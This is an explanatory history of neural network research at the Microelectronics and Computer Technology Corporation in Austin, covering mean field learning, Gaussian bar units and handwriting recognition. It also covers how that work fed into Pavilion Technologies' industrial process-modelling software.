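# Neural network research at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation and the founding of Pavilion Technologies

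## What was MCC, and why did it study neural networks?

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research consortium in Austin, Texas, which American computer and semiconductor companies founded in 1982 and closed in 2000. In artificial intelligence, it is best known for Cyc, a very large store of hand-written knowledge. From the late 1980s, its researchers also worked on neural networks, which are functions built from many simple connected units. A computer learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from examples. In the early 1990s, Pavilion Technologies, a company that used neural networks to predict and control industrial processes, drew on some of that work.

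### A consortium built to answer Japan

In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that would reason more like humans. Japanese firms had already beaten American ones in consumer electronics, and William Norris, the founder of the computer maker Control Data, used the threat to persuade rivals to pool their research in MCC. According to Texas Monthly, ten companies joined at the start, among them Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices. Each paid $500,000 for its share and then subscribed separately to the projects it wanted. Joint research between competitors raised antitrust concerns, so in 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act to protect it. Austin beat more than a hundred other cities for MCC's headquarters in 1983, helped by a $22 million building at a rent of $1 a year.

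Doug Lenat, who ran the Cyc project, recalled at a meeting transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) that about 20 companies each paid $2 million to $3 million a year, or $40 million to $50 million in all. He also insisted that MCC took no government money until its last few years. However, Lundstrom's slides from around 1990, *An overview of MCC and its Research*, describe an MCC project on parallel computers that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was funding. By the mid-1990s, Texas Monthly reported, almost 40 percent of the budget came from government.

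The founders had expected member companies to lend MCC their researchers. The companies would not lend their best people, so Bobby Ray Inman, the retired admiral who ran MCC until 1986, hired about 90 percent of the research staff from outside those companies, including some from universities. Under Inman, MCC had a reputation for long-term goals and little pressure to produce anything it could sell, which suited speculative work.

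Most of MCC's AI research was symbolic, meaning that people wrote down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. The Cyc project took this approach furthest. Starting in 1984, Lenat's team tried to enter by hand the millions of facts that people take for granted. They hoped that later programs could build on this common sense. Other MCC researchers built tools for expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules) and a database language based on logic. Neural networks, by contrast, start without written rules.

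### How a neural network computes and learns

Each unit in a network does a small sum. Suppose a unit has two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8 and −0.4. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

(1.0 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = 0.6

It then passes the sum through an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−sum), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here the output is about 0.65. Other units take that output as an input, and the network's behaviour depends on all the weights together.

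Older units were cruder and switched on when the sum reached a threshold. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, which reprints a February 1989 article, gives the standard examples. With two on-off inputs, weights of one and a threshold of two, the unit switches on only when both inputs are on. With a threshold of one, either input is enough. But no choice of weights lets a single unit compute "exclusive or", which means one input or the other but not both. The threshold would have to be above zero and each weight alone would have to reach it, yet the two weights together would have to fall short of it.

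Adding one unit solves this problem. The new unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. When both inputs are on, the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off; when just one is on, it receives 1 and switches on. A unit like this, between the inputs and the outputs, is called a hidden unit. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made the limits of networks without hidden units famous in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Researchers knew that hidden units would help but had no good general way to train them, because the examples give the right answer only for the outputs.

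Backpropagation supplies the missing information. Suppose the right answer in the example above was 1, so the output of 0.65 was too low by 0.35. The method multiplies this error by the slope of the S-shaped function at that point (0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23) to get an error signal of about 0.08. Each weight then changes by the error signal times its input, times a step size. With a step size of one, the weights become about 0.88 and −0.36, and the same inputs now give 0.67, slightly closer to 1. For a hidden unit, the method multiplies the error signal of each unit it feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the hidden unit's own slope. Error signals therefore pass backwards through the network, and every weight gets its own correction. Training repeats this over many examples, usually many times.

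A Boltzmann machine learns differently. Its units switch on and off at random, each with a probability that rises with the weighted sum of its neighbours' states, and every connection has the same weight in both directions. In training, the trainer first holds some units at the values of an example and records how often each pair of connected units is on together. The trainer then releases those units, lets the network run and records the same frequencies again. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference, so the free-running network gradually comes to resemble the data. Calculating the frequencies exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of units, as *Boltzmann Machine Learning Using Mean Field Theory* explains, and even 30 units have about a billion possible on-off patterns. In practice the trainer has to estimate the frequencies by running the network for a long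 time, and the difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either one.

### The revival of connectionism

Connectionism is the approach to AI and cognitive science that explains intelligent behaviour by networks of simple units instead of explicit rules. It lost most of its American support after 1969 but revived in the 1980s, first with the physicist John Hopfield's work in 1982 and the Boltzmann machine, and then with two publications in 1986. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) tells the story through James McClelland, one of the psychologists involved. He, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton belonged to the group that set out the theory in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In the same year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in *Nature*. Others had found the method independently, and Paul Werbos had developed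 the underlying calculation in the early 1970s. By McClelland's account, the demonstration of what networks could learn with backpropagation won people over.

The most widely known demonstration was NETtalk, a neural network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce English. It had about 300 units and over 10,000 connections. After training, it was right about 95 percent of the time on its training text and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, still pronounced English better, but connectionists were more impressed that NETtalk took one summer of work while DECtalk's rules took years.

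Meeting attendance gives some idea of how quickly interest in neural networks grew. About 60 people attended a neural network meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985, and 160 attended one in Utah in 1986. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) puts attendance at the June 1987 meeting in San Diego at about 2,000.

That study was the government's attempt to find out whether the excitement was justified. It ran from October 1987 to February 1988, and its panels heard about 250 presentations, including one from Minsky. The director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, considered the field's work serious but complained of "hype and extravagant claims". The panels concluded that networks had shown real abilities in vision, speech, signal processing and robotics, though on a smaller scale than one might wish, and that existing hardware was limiting applications. Popular Science reported that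 the recommendation was for $400 million over eight years.

DARPA agreed to much less. In November 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* reported a programme of $33 million over 17 months, after which the agency would decide whether to continue. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* instead described a two-year "seed grant" programme, and other reporting gave the length as 28 months. Craig Fields, then DARPA's deputy director of research and later the head of MCC, called the programme a gamble. DARPA hoped that large networks would do well on large problems, but Fields admitted that the theory was not good enough to support that hope.

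Private money was also going into neural networks. Johnson's *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S* described dozens of small companies, some of them already selling programs to predict the stock market. Popular Science counted more than 100 companies of all sizes working on neural networks by early 1989. Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer in San Diego sold circuit boards that ran networks on ordinary computers, and Nestor in Rhode Island sold software for tasks such as reading handwritten numbers on cheques. Companies like these were already selling neural network products before MCC's researchers took their own work to market.

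### The group in Austin

The earliest clear sign of neural network research at MCC is a 1987 paper by Carsten Peterson and James Anderson, *A Mean Field Theory Learning Algorithm for Neural Networks*, which gave MCC's Austin address. It proposed a faster way to train Boltzmann machines by solving a set of equations for the units' average values instead of using long random sampling. The method came from physics, and Peterson was a physicist, later at Lund University in Sweden. Eric Hartman soon joined this research, and Peterson and Hartman (1989) compared the method with backpropagation in *Explorations of the mean field theory learning algorithm*.

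A second line of work at MCC was reading hand-printed characters. Gale Martin, James Pittman and James Keeler worked on this, and Keeler brought in the most prominent outside collaborator, David Rumelhart, one of the inventors of the modern form of backpropagation. *Integrated Segmentation and Recognition of Hand-Printed Numerals*, which Keeler and Rumelhart wrote with Wee-Kheng Leow, lists Keeler at MCC, Rumelhart in Stanford's psychology department, and Leow at both MCC and the University of Texas. Rumelhart was therefore working directly with the Austin group, though he formally remained at Stanford.

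MCC had a separate neural network group, whose technical reports it issued in a series labelled ACT-NN. ACT stood for Advanced Computing Technology, the division that also contained the AI laboratory and Cyc. Lundstrom notes that the "Neural Nets program" had recently moved up to the same level as the Human Interface Laboratory. The slides are undated, but they describe a data-conversion project as nearly complete. That project seems to be the one that left MCC as a separate company in 1990, which would date the move to about 1989 or 1990.

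Some of the group also tried to design hardware. In a network where every unit connects to every other, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of units, and wiring them on a chip quickly becomes hard. Optics was attractive because light beams can cross without interfering. Peterson and Redfield (1988), in *Adaptive Learning With Hidden Units Using A Single Photorefractive Crystal*, proposed storing the weights in a crystal whose optical properties change where light strikes it. Steve Redfield was a physicist at MCC who came to optics from a database project that slow disk drives had delayed. The optics group in the same division was studying holographic storage. Peterson and Redfield's simulation included some of the flaws of a real crystal, such as the decay of stored information and the weakening of the beams.

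Keeler and Hartman joined them for a more general design. In *An optoelectronic architecture for multilayer learning in a single photorefractive crystal*, Peterson, Redfield and colleagues (1990) separated the connections by their location in the crystal, whereas most designs used different angles of light. The same crystal could then serve both backpropagation and the mean field method. Peterson, Redfield and colleagues (1990) also described the design in the journal *Optical Engineering*. The results came from simulations, and there is no public sign that MCC built the machine.

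The public record does not show when the group was founded, how large its budget and staff were, or which member companies paid for it. The published papers name eight people with MCC connections, including Redfield and Leow, but the group may have been larger. Lundstrom puts MCC's total staff at more than 400, so neural networks were probably a small part of its work. The work was also not very visible outside MCC. The list of presentations in the DARPA study, which covers most of the American field, includes no speaker from MCC. When asked in 2018 what MCC's money had gone into, Lenat mentioned databases, crystal storage and user interfaces but not neural networks.

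No known document records why MCC began studying neural networks. The most likely explanation is that its members were interested. Five of the 20 shareholders on Lundstrom's list (Bellcore, Honeywell, Hughes, Martin Marietta and Rockwell) sent speakers to the DARPA study to talk about neural networks or their uses, on subjects from learning chips to robot control. A consortium existed to do early research that such companies would otherwise each pay for alone, and MCC already had staff with the freedom to try it. By the mid-1990s, according to Texas Monthly, many corporate clients were using MCC's neural network software, which was especially good at deciphering handwritten characters.

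## What did MCC's neural network researchers find?

The group's first published result was the mean field method for training Boltzmann machines. Its members later studied units with a bell-shaped response, which they proposed using to predict measurements in factories. They also trained networks that read handwriting.

### Averages in place of random sampling

A Boltzmann machine's units can be given the value +1 when on and −1 when off. While a unit's neighbours stay fixed, its chance of being on is proportional to e^(h/T) and its chance of being off to e^(−h/T), where h is the weighted sum of the neighbours' values and the temperature T sets how random the switching is. The unit's average value is then exactly tanh(h/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

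In the real network the neighbours switch too, so h keeps changing. The mean field approximation ignores these fluctuations and uses each neighbour's average instead of its changing value. Peterson and Anderson (1988), in *Neural Networks and NP-complete Optimization Problems*, derive one equation for each unit:

V_i = tanh( Σ_j w_ij V_j / T )

V_i is the average value of unit i, and w_ij is the weight between units i and j. Each average depends on the others, so the computer starts from guesses close to zero and recalculates each average in turn until they stop changing.

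The learning rule keeps its form, except that products of averages replace the recorded frequencies:

change in w_ij = step size × (V_i V_j with the data imposed − V_i V_j without it)

In a two-unit example, A and B are connected by a weight of 0.5, the temperature is 1, and A also receives a constant input of 0.5. The equations are V_A = tanh(0.5 + 0.5 V_B) and V_B = tanh(0.5 V_A). Starting from V_B = 0, the first round gives 0.46 for A and 0.23 for B, the second gives 0.55 and 0.27, and the values settle at about 0.56 and 0.27, with a product of 0.15. If both units are on in the training example, their product with the data imposed is 1. A step size of 0.1 then raises the weight by 0.1 × (1 − 0.15), to about 0.58.

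A network this small has only four on-off patterns, so the exact answer is easy to calculate. The true averages are 0.46 and 0.21, fairly close to the mean field values. But the true average of the product is 0.46, three times the mean field figure, because connected units tend to switch together and the approximation treats them as independent. Here the error only makes the weight change too large, but in other cases it is more serious.

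In their 1987 paper, Peterson and Anderson reported that the method was 10 to 30 times faster than sampling and learned better on three small tasks: exclusive-or, the encoder problem (passing a pattern through a narrow layer of hidden units and reproducing it on the other side) and line symmetry (recognising whether a row of on-off values is a mirror image of itself). Peterson and Hartman then found that the method generalised about as well as backpropagation and usually needed far fewer passes through the training examples. Fewer passes do not necessarily mean less computing time, though, because each pass involves more work: the computer has to solve the equations both with and without the right answer imposed. Peterson and Hartman also used the network as a memory that completes partial patterns. With N visible and N hidden units, it could store about 4N patterns.

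At first, the case for the learning rule was based on simulations and an analogy with the Boltzmann machine. In *Deterministic Boltzmann Learning Performs Steepest Descent in Weight-Space*, Hinton (1989) proved that the rule moves the weights downhill on the same error function as the original method, except at rare jumps.

Peterson and Anderson also applied the mean field equations to graph bisection, a problem that involves no learning. The task is to split a set of points into two equal halves while cutting as few of the links between them as possible, which resembles laying out a circuit. They gave each point a unit whose sign showed which half it belonged to, connected the units of linked points with positive weights, and added a penalty for unequal halves. On graphs of 20 to 2,000 points, the solutions were competitive with those of standard methods, and the running time grew roughly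 in proportion to the size of the graph. The mean field method needed only one well-chosen temperature and ran much faster than simulated annealing, which searches at random while slowly lowering the temperature.

### Why mean field learning failed, and what survived

In another two-unit example, with a weight of 2 and no other input, the units agree about 98 percent of the time. They are both on as often as they are both off, so each unit's true average is zero. Solving the mean field equations instead gives about 0.96 for both units or −0.96 for both, depending on the starting guess, so the approximation describes only one of the network's two typical states.

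In *Mixture Representations for Inference and Learning in Boltzmann Machines*, Lawrence, Bishop and Jordan (1998) trained a two-unit network on this kind of problem, using two examples with both units on and one with both off. Mean field learning was unstable, and its averages swung between the two states. When they replaced the single set of averages with a weighted mixture of two sets, learning was almost indistinguishable from exact training. They concluded that the original method often fails on problems of practical interest. They also cited Galland (1993), who attributed the failure to the assumption that units are independent, which is especially poor in networks with several hidden layers.

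Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*, offered a further explanation. When the data are imposed, learning tends to change the network so that the approximation fits it better. The free-running term has a minus sign in the learning rule, so there learning tends to make the approximation worse. They therefore kept mean field averages for the half with the data imposed and went back to sampling for the other half. This way they trained Boltzmann machines with several hidden layers and millions of weights on images of handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects. Half of the 1987 method therefore worked well on networks far larger than MCC's.

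The idea had more influence in statistics. Variational inference methods approximate a probability distribution that is too complicated to calculate with by searching a simpler family of distributions for the closest match. If the simpler family treats every variable as independent, this search leads to the mean field equations above for a Boltzmann machine. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, call the 1987 paper "arguably the first variational procedure" for a particular model and credit it, along with insights from physics, with prompting a flurry of similar methods in the 1990s. In one of these, *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan (1996) cited the time that Peterson and Anderson had saved, and they extended the approach to networks whose connections run in one direction. Such networks do not have the free-running term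 that caused the trouble in Boltzmann machines.

Mean field methods began in statistical physics (Zhang, Bütepage and colleagues, *Advances in Variational Inference*, 2017), so Peterson and Anderson's contribution was to bring one into neural network training. Blei and colleagues also describe a separate line of work that Hinton and Drew van Camp started in 1993. Still, of the MCC results covered here, Peterson and Anderson's has the best-documented influence on later machine learning.

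### Gaussian units and Gaussian bars

An ordinary hidden unit responds more and more strongly as its weighted sum rises. A Gaussian unit instead responds most strongly at one point, its centre, and less with distance in any direction. For a single input x, with centre μ and width σ, the response is a bell-shaped bump:

g(x) = e^(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

For several inputs, a standard Gaussian unit multiplies the bumps, so it responds only when every input is near its own centre.

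Hartman, Keeler and Kowalski (1990), in *Layered Neural Networks with Gaussian Hidden Units as Universal Approximations*, showed that a network with one layer of Gaussian hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough units. This is plausible because someone could cover the range of the inputs with a grid of narrow bumps and set the height of each to match the function at that point. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that its size will be practical. With ten positions for each input, the grid needs 100 units for two inputs and a million for six, and a factory may have dozens of measurements to use as inputs.

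Keeler and Hartman looked for a more efficient unit. MCC first owned their patent, *Neural network with semi-localized non-linear mapping of the input space*, which later passed to other companies. The patent describes "Gaussian bar" units, which add the bumps instead of multiplying them. Suppose both bumps have their centre at 0 and a width of 1, and the inputs are 0 and 3. The bumps then have heights of 1 and about 0.01. Multiplying them gives about 0.01, so a standard Gaussian unit barely responds, while adding them gives about 1.01. A Gaussian bar unit responds whenever either input is near its centre, and twice as strongly when both are. Plotted against the two inputs, its response forms a cross of one vertical and one horizontal bar.

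The patent's example uses four of these units. Their four vertical and four horizontal bars cross in sixteen places, so the four units cover sixteen regions. Units of the kind John Moody developed each respond in only one small area, so covering the same regions would take sixteen of them. Training can adjust the centres, widths and heights by backpropagation, and can also use a clustering method to place the bars where the data lie.

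The saving limits what a single layer of Gaussian bars can represent. Each bar has one height along its whole length, so eight numbers fix the heights of all sixteen crossings. If two vertical bars have heights a and b, and two horizontal bars have heights c and d, their four crossings have heights a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d. The sum of the first and last always equals the sum of the middle two, so one diagonal pair cannot both be above a threshold while the other pair are both below it, as the exclusive-or problem requires. A single layer therefore suits processes in which each input has its own curved effect on the result. It cannot capture cases where the effect of one input reverses depending on another without further layers.

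In the patent's example of learning, the network estimates one of three related series of measurements from the other two. The patent lists impurity levels in a chemical plant and the yield of a semiconductor wafer process as possible outputs. Keeler and Hartman were therefore already considering industrial prediction while they worked at MCC.

### Reading digits from bank cheques

The obvious uses for handwriting recognition at the time were reading paper documents and replacing the keyboard of a portable computer with a stylus. Most earlier systems used learning only to classify characters by features that people had chosen in advance. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* (1989), Martin and Pittman instead gave their networks the image, a grey-scale grid of 15 by 24 points, and used backpropagation to learn the features.

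The researchers had 40,000 digits from bank cheques and set aside 4,000 of them for testing. They collected 8,600 capital letters that more than 110 people wrote with a stylus, and tested on letters from 18 people whose writing was not in the training set. The best networks misclassified 4 percent of the digits and 5 percent of the letters. When the networks rejected 10 percent of inputs as too uncertain to classify, the errors fell to 1 percent for digits and 2 percent for letters.

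The paper also reports an error rate of 0.001 percent for digits at 35 percent rejection, but this cannot be right. About 2,600 test digits would remain, so a single mistake would make the error rate 0.04 percent. The 0.001 is probably a fraction, which would mean 0.1 percent.

A person who classified the same test digits got 3.4 percent wrong, so the best network was close to human accuracy on these images. But bank staff who read digits directly from cheques make almost no mistakes. The difference arose because the software that cut each digit out of the cheque sometimes did it badly. Martin and Pittman concluded that further progress on the digits would require better cutting, or segmentation.

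Martin and Pittman also found that varying a network's capacity, roughly its number of free weights, barely changed its accuracy on new digits. They were testing the claim in standard learning theory that a network able to fit more patterns needs more examples before it generalises well. Their digit networks had from 50 to 383 hidden units, and from 18,560 to 142,103 free weights and thresholds. They then tried a design in which the hidden units in each group shared the same weights but took input from different parts of the image. It had 4,857 free parameters, against 62,210 for a fully connected network, but it did only slightly better, mainly when training examples were scarce. Every design improved with more training data.

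About 5,000 examples were enough to get the largest networks' errors below 10 percent, although an estimate by Eric Baum and David Haussler implied that they would need about a million. Martin and Pittman suggested two reasons for the difference. The estimate covers the worst case over all possible functions, and recognizing handwriting is probably much easier. Backpropagation also changes the weights gradually, so it may search only a small fraction of the functions that a network could represent.

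The researchers were cautious about their finding that network size hardly matters. They usually stopped training when training error reached 2 to 3 percent, which helps prevent a network from memorising its examples, and they acknowledged that counting connections may be a poor measure of capacity. Later work on much larger networks partly supports the finding, since networks with far more weights than training examples often generalise well. But in today's large language models, adding weights as well as data improves performance, so the finding does not hold for every task.

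### Learning which digits are present, not where

Segmentation is hard because software often cannot find where one digit ends and the next begins until it has recognized the digits. Keeler and colleagues therefore trained a network to do both at once, using labels that listed only which digits were in an image, so pictures of "35" and "53" had the same label.

The network slides the same feature detectors across the whole image, and their outputs feed a separate sheet of units for each digit. Each unit in the sheet for 6, for example, looks for a 6 at one location. It takes a weighted sum of the features there, n_j, and produces an activity X_j = e^(n_j), which stands for the strength of the evidence. Adding up the activities in the sheet gives a total S, and the network's probability that the image contains a 6 somewhere is

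p = S / (1 + S)

The learning rule follows in two steps. Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = S, so S is the odds that a 6 is present. Let t be 1 if there is a 6 and 0 if there is not. With the usual error measure for probabilities, called cross-entropy, the correction to the logarithm of the odds is simply t − p. The remaining step is to find how much each location affects that logarithm. Raising n_j slightly raises log S by X_j/S times as much, so the correction at location j is

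(t − p) × X_j / S

The locations thus share the error in proportion to their activity. If two locations have activities of 1,000 and 100 and the rest are inactive, they receive 10/11 and 1/11 of the correction. When the digit is present, the more active location gets most of the increase, so the gap between them widens. After enough training, each sheet has a sharp peak above the digit it detects, although the network is never given the digit's position.

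Keeler and colleagues tested the network on random pairs of digits placed side by side. The computer maker NCR supplied the digits, which came from financial documents. About 15 percent of the pairs touched or overlapped. The network got both digits right in 81 percent of new pairs, or about 90 percent of single digits. It recognised 95 percent of digits that stood alone. When the researchers moved the digits closer, so that about half the pairs touched, the network read 80 percent of the touching pairs, and a person could not read about half of those it missed. That last test used only 100 pairs, and the spacing was artificial. The researchers did not claim to have beaten conventional systems overall.

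They also noted that the idea predated their paper, since Rumelhart had presented the algorithm and network design at a workshop in Les Arcs, France, in February 1989. Researchers later called this type of problem multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of items and the learner has to work out which item is responsible. The MCC network is an early example, in which the group is the set of locations in an image.

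In *A Self-Organizing Integrated Segmentation And Recognition Neural Net* (1991), Keeler and Rumelhart applied a larger version to numbers that Census Bureau field staff had written on forms. They first trained it on about 33,000 hand-segmented digits, then on unsegmented two- and three-digit numbers, which added about 45,000 digits with little extra work. They used the numbers the staff were supposed to write as labels, even though some staff had written something else.

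These networks used squared error instead of cross-entropy. The corrections to any two locations are still proportional to their activities, but the total correction becomes very small when the network is nearly certain, even if it is wrong.

Two networks read each field (one handwritten number on a form), and the system rejected the field if their readings differed or either network had low confidence. On 1,000 fields averaging four digits, it rejected 17 percent and read 99.3 percent of the rest correctly. On a larger test of 5,000 fields, it had to reject 23 percent of the four-digit numbers to reach 99 percent accuracy. Keeler and Rumelhart considered the results competitive with those reported for commercial products, but warned that the rejection rate could vary by 7 percent or more between test sets, even with more than 1,000 fields in each.

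The learning rule is poorly suited to numbers such as "288" because it is based on the assumption that each digit appears at most once. The two 8s compete for the same correction, which tends to go to only one of them. Digits repeat in one in ten random two-digit numbers and more than a quarter of random three-digit ones. Keeler and Rumelhart left these cases in the training set, and the network learned anyway. After training, they read the answer from the peaks at each location instead of the totals, so the network could in principle report two 8s in different places.

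## How did the research become a company?

MCC's members paid for research that they often failed to use, so around 1990 MCC began to let researchers start their own companies. Pavilion Technologies was one of the first four. It drew on know-how from MCC and from the chemical manufacturers DuPont and Eastman Chemical.

### Why MCC began to spin off companies

MCC's founders expected the member companies to turn its results into products, but Texas Monthly reported that MCC's progress reports often sat on a shelf or went to junior employees with little influence. When a member did send someone to Austin, it often chose one of its own researchers, who saw MCC as a competitor for money. NCR, which had supplied the digits for Keeler's recognition network, was an exception and regularly sent scientists to look for technology it could use.

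Grant Dove, who took over from Inman in 1986, allowed the first spin-offs reluctantly because he feared losing good staff. But some researchers had spent years on work that no member would pay to turn into a product. One of them, Katherine Hammer, had written software for moving data between incompatible databases. None of the companies that sponsored her work wanted to sell the software, so she left to sell it herself.

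Craig Fields, who joined MCC from DARPA and later replaced Dove, was much keener on the idea. Tech Monitor's *America’s flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* traces the change to 1990, when MCC appointed a new chairman and concluded that its technology was good but earned its members too little. Fields told Texas Monthly that members had the first chance to invest the extra money a technology needed, and that outsiders could invest if the members declined. MCC would license the technology to the new company and collect payments if the company made a profit. Fields also gave many of MCC's staff shares in the spin-offs.

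The first four spin-offs, all in Austin, were Hammer's Evolutionary Technologies, Corporate Memory Systems, Pavilion, and Tamarack Storage Devices. Corporate Memory Systems made software for mapping the ideas and documents in a project, and Steve Redfield founded Tamarack to develop holographic storage.

In September 1992 Fields set up MCC Ventures, a subsidiary to commercialise research from MCC and elsewhere. Its first outside partner, a small chip company, drew MCC into a lawsuit over trade secrets, and in 1994 a jury awarded more than $26 million against MCC. The two sides later settled for an undisclosed amount.

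Besides the lawsuit, the board was worried about MCC's revenue, which had fallen from a high of $70 million a year to about $40 million. Some directors also thought MCC Ventures was taking good people and management's attention away from the main projects. Researchers had begun to assume their work would end up in a company, which affected the direction of some projects. Fields resigned in March 1994, and his successor, John McRary, dissolved MCC Ventures. MCC told Tech Monitor that the subsidiary had made MCC look as if it was becoming a venture capital organisation. MCC was still willing to create companies, but not at the expense of its shared research.

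### When Pavilion began, and who was involved

Sources disagree about when Pavilion started. Texas Monthly puts it around the middle of 1990, while Tech Monitor implies January 1992. Tinham says in *Smart controls spread beyond refining* that Pavilion had started 12 years earlier, which would mean 1991, but only if that undated article appeared in 2003.

The dates of MCC's other spin-offs are also uncertain. Texas Monthly reports that Hammer became president of Evolutionary Technologies in 1990, Tech Monitor dates the company to January 1991, and another Tech Monitor report says it left MCC in February. A team can take a year or more to turn a plan into a separate business, so the dates may refer to different stages.

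Pavilion most likely started as a working business in January 1992. Tech Monitor gives that month and links it to a particular product. The patents are consistent with this date, since the earliest of the Pavilion patents that cite MCC's Gaussian bar patent have a priority date (the date used to judge whether an invention is new) of 10 June 1992.

Keeler is the clearest personal link between the two organisations. One of the June 1992 inventions was a "residual activation neural network", and a later patent application with the same title names him.

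None of these accounts names Pavilion's founders or first investors, or lists all the MCC staff who moved. MCC paid for Tamarack's first year, but it is unclear whether MCC did the same for Pavilion or how much of Pavilion it owned.

### What came from DuPont, Eastman and MCC

In a company profile on the Inknowvation website, Pavilion credited its founding to "intellectual capital" from DuPont, Eastman Chemical and MCC. Eastman's contribution is unclear, but DuPont's is easier to trace because it owned several patents on using neural networks in factories.

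An ordinary industrial controller works like an oven's thermostat. It compares one measurement, such as the temperature, with a set point, the value it tries to hold, and adjusts one thing, such as the heat. Someone still has to choose the set point, and in a factory this was often an operator, who looked at many measurements at once and drew on experience. A formula with one input and one output could not imitate that, and writing the rules for an expert system required a complete understanding of the task.

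Skeirik (1992), in *Computer neural network supervisory process control system and method*, replaced the operator with a neural network. The network takes measurements from the plant as inputs and learns from operators' changes to the set point. At regular intervals, the computer subtracts the previous set point from the current one and uses the difference as the training target.

Suppose operators usually raise an oven from 180 to 185 degrees when the measurements indicate a damp batch. The network learns to recommend a rise of 5 degrees whenever it receives similar measurements. The training data must also include the many intervals when the operator changed nothing, so that the network learns when to leave the set point alone. After training, the network adjusts the set point, and the ordinary controller continues to hold the temperature there. The engineer can set upper and lower limits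 for each measurement so that a broken sensor does not distort the network's recommendations.

Another DuPont patent, *Historical database training method for neural networks*, deals with measurements that arrive late. For example, carpet fibre has to take dye evenly. Testing for this can be slow and expensive, while temperatures are usually quick and cheap to measure. The plant's database stores each measurement with the time it was taken. If a laboratory reports at 4 p.m. on fibre from 10 a.m., the computer looks up the 10 a.m. measurements and pairs them with the laboratory's result to make a training example. New examples replace the oldest, so the network can follow gradual changes in the process.

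In a closely related patent, *Neural network process measurement and control*, the controller uses the network's estimate in place of the missing measurement. If the estimates drift too far from the laboratory's results, the system can stop using them.

These patents use a standard network with a single hidden layer as their example. The inventions are mostly in the surrounding system, which collects the data, matches it by time and passes the results to a controller. The inventions therefore complemented the work of MCC's researchers, who had mainly studied the networks themselves.

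However, Pavilion did not own DuPont's patents when it started. Richard Skeirik assigned the supervisory control patent to DuPont on 3 August 1990, and DuPont transferred it to Pavilion only on 2 August 2001, together with the historical database patent. Pavilion may have had a licence before then, which would explain why it counted DuPont among its founding sources, but the ownership records do not show whether it had one.

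Keeler and Hartman assigned the patent on Gaussian bar units to MCC in June 1990. It did not go to Pavilion, but passed to Stovokor Technology, a California company, in January 2004, more than three years after MCC closed.

Pavilion may still have used MCC's work. MCC planned to earn money from spin-offs through licences, so Pavilion could have used the invention without owning it. Keeler also took his knowledge and experience with him, which patent records would not show. At least 15 later Pavilion patents cite the Gaussian bar patent. Their subjects include training with missing data, measuring how much each input matters and estimating a factory's emissions. The citations show that the subjects were related, but not that Pavilion's software used Gaussian bars.

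### Process Insights

Pavilion's first product was Process Insights, a program for production engineers whose factories stored large amounts of data but made little use of it. An undated advertisement, Pavilion Technologies' *Process Insights*, promised that it could optimise a complex process in a few days instead of the months or years older methods took. The program would learn from past production data how the inputs to a process affected its outputs. The engineer would not have to write rules or equations, interrupt production or know anything about neural networks.

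Pavilion advertised a combination of neural networks, fuzzy logic (which allows degrees of truth between true and false) and the theory of chaotic systems. The group at MCC had also been interested in chaos, and the example in Keeler and Hartman's patent used three chaotic series of measurements.

Once the engineer had a model, Process Insights could predict how the process would behave, show which inputs most affected results such as yield and waste, and recommend set points. A companion program, RunTime Software Controller, did this with live data and could send its recommended set points to the operator's screen or straight to the control system. According to Pavilion Technologies, both programs ran on VAX computers with the VMS operating system. Digital Equipment, one of MCC's founding members, made the computers and the operating system.

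Pavilion claimed in an advertisement that several leading petrochemical companies were already using Process Insights. It said the program had improved product quality by 30 percent on a 30-year-old chemical line that engineers had modelled exhaustively, and was saving another chemical unit hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Pavilion did not name the plants or explain how quality was measured, and it said such results were never published because they were proprietary. The claims are weak evidence, but they show what Pavilion thought would persuade a plant manager.

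### From Foxboro to Rockwell

Pavilion also reached customers through companies that already supplied factories with control systems. By 1995 one of these, Foxboro, was selling Pavilion's software for its I/A Series control system under the name Intelligent Insights. The product sheet, Schneider Electric's *Intelligent Insights Neural Net Modeling Solutions*, describes a range that had grown to include separate programs for preparing data, analysing a process, checking sensors, running boilers and estimating emissions. Customers could also build soft sensors, which use continuous measurements to estimate a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure directly.

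Foxboro repeated Pavilion's assurance that users needed no knowledge of AI, but warned that every application running on live data would require engineering services, either from Foxboro or from the customer. Foxboro thought the largest return could come from using the software for analysis on a desktop computer, separately from the control system. Much of the software's value may therefore have come from helping engineers understand their plants rather than from controlling them.

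In January 2000, Process Engineering's *ABB sets out its stall with Pavilion* (2000) reported a similar agreement with ABB Industrial Systems, another supplier of factory automation. Buyers of ABB's information management products would get Pavilion's tools for exploring data and running simulations. They could then pay an upgrade fee to switch on the soft sensors, control and optimisation.

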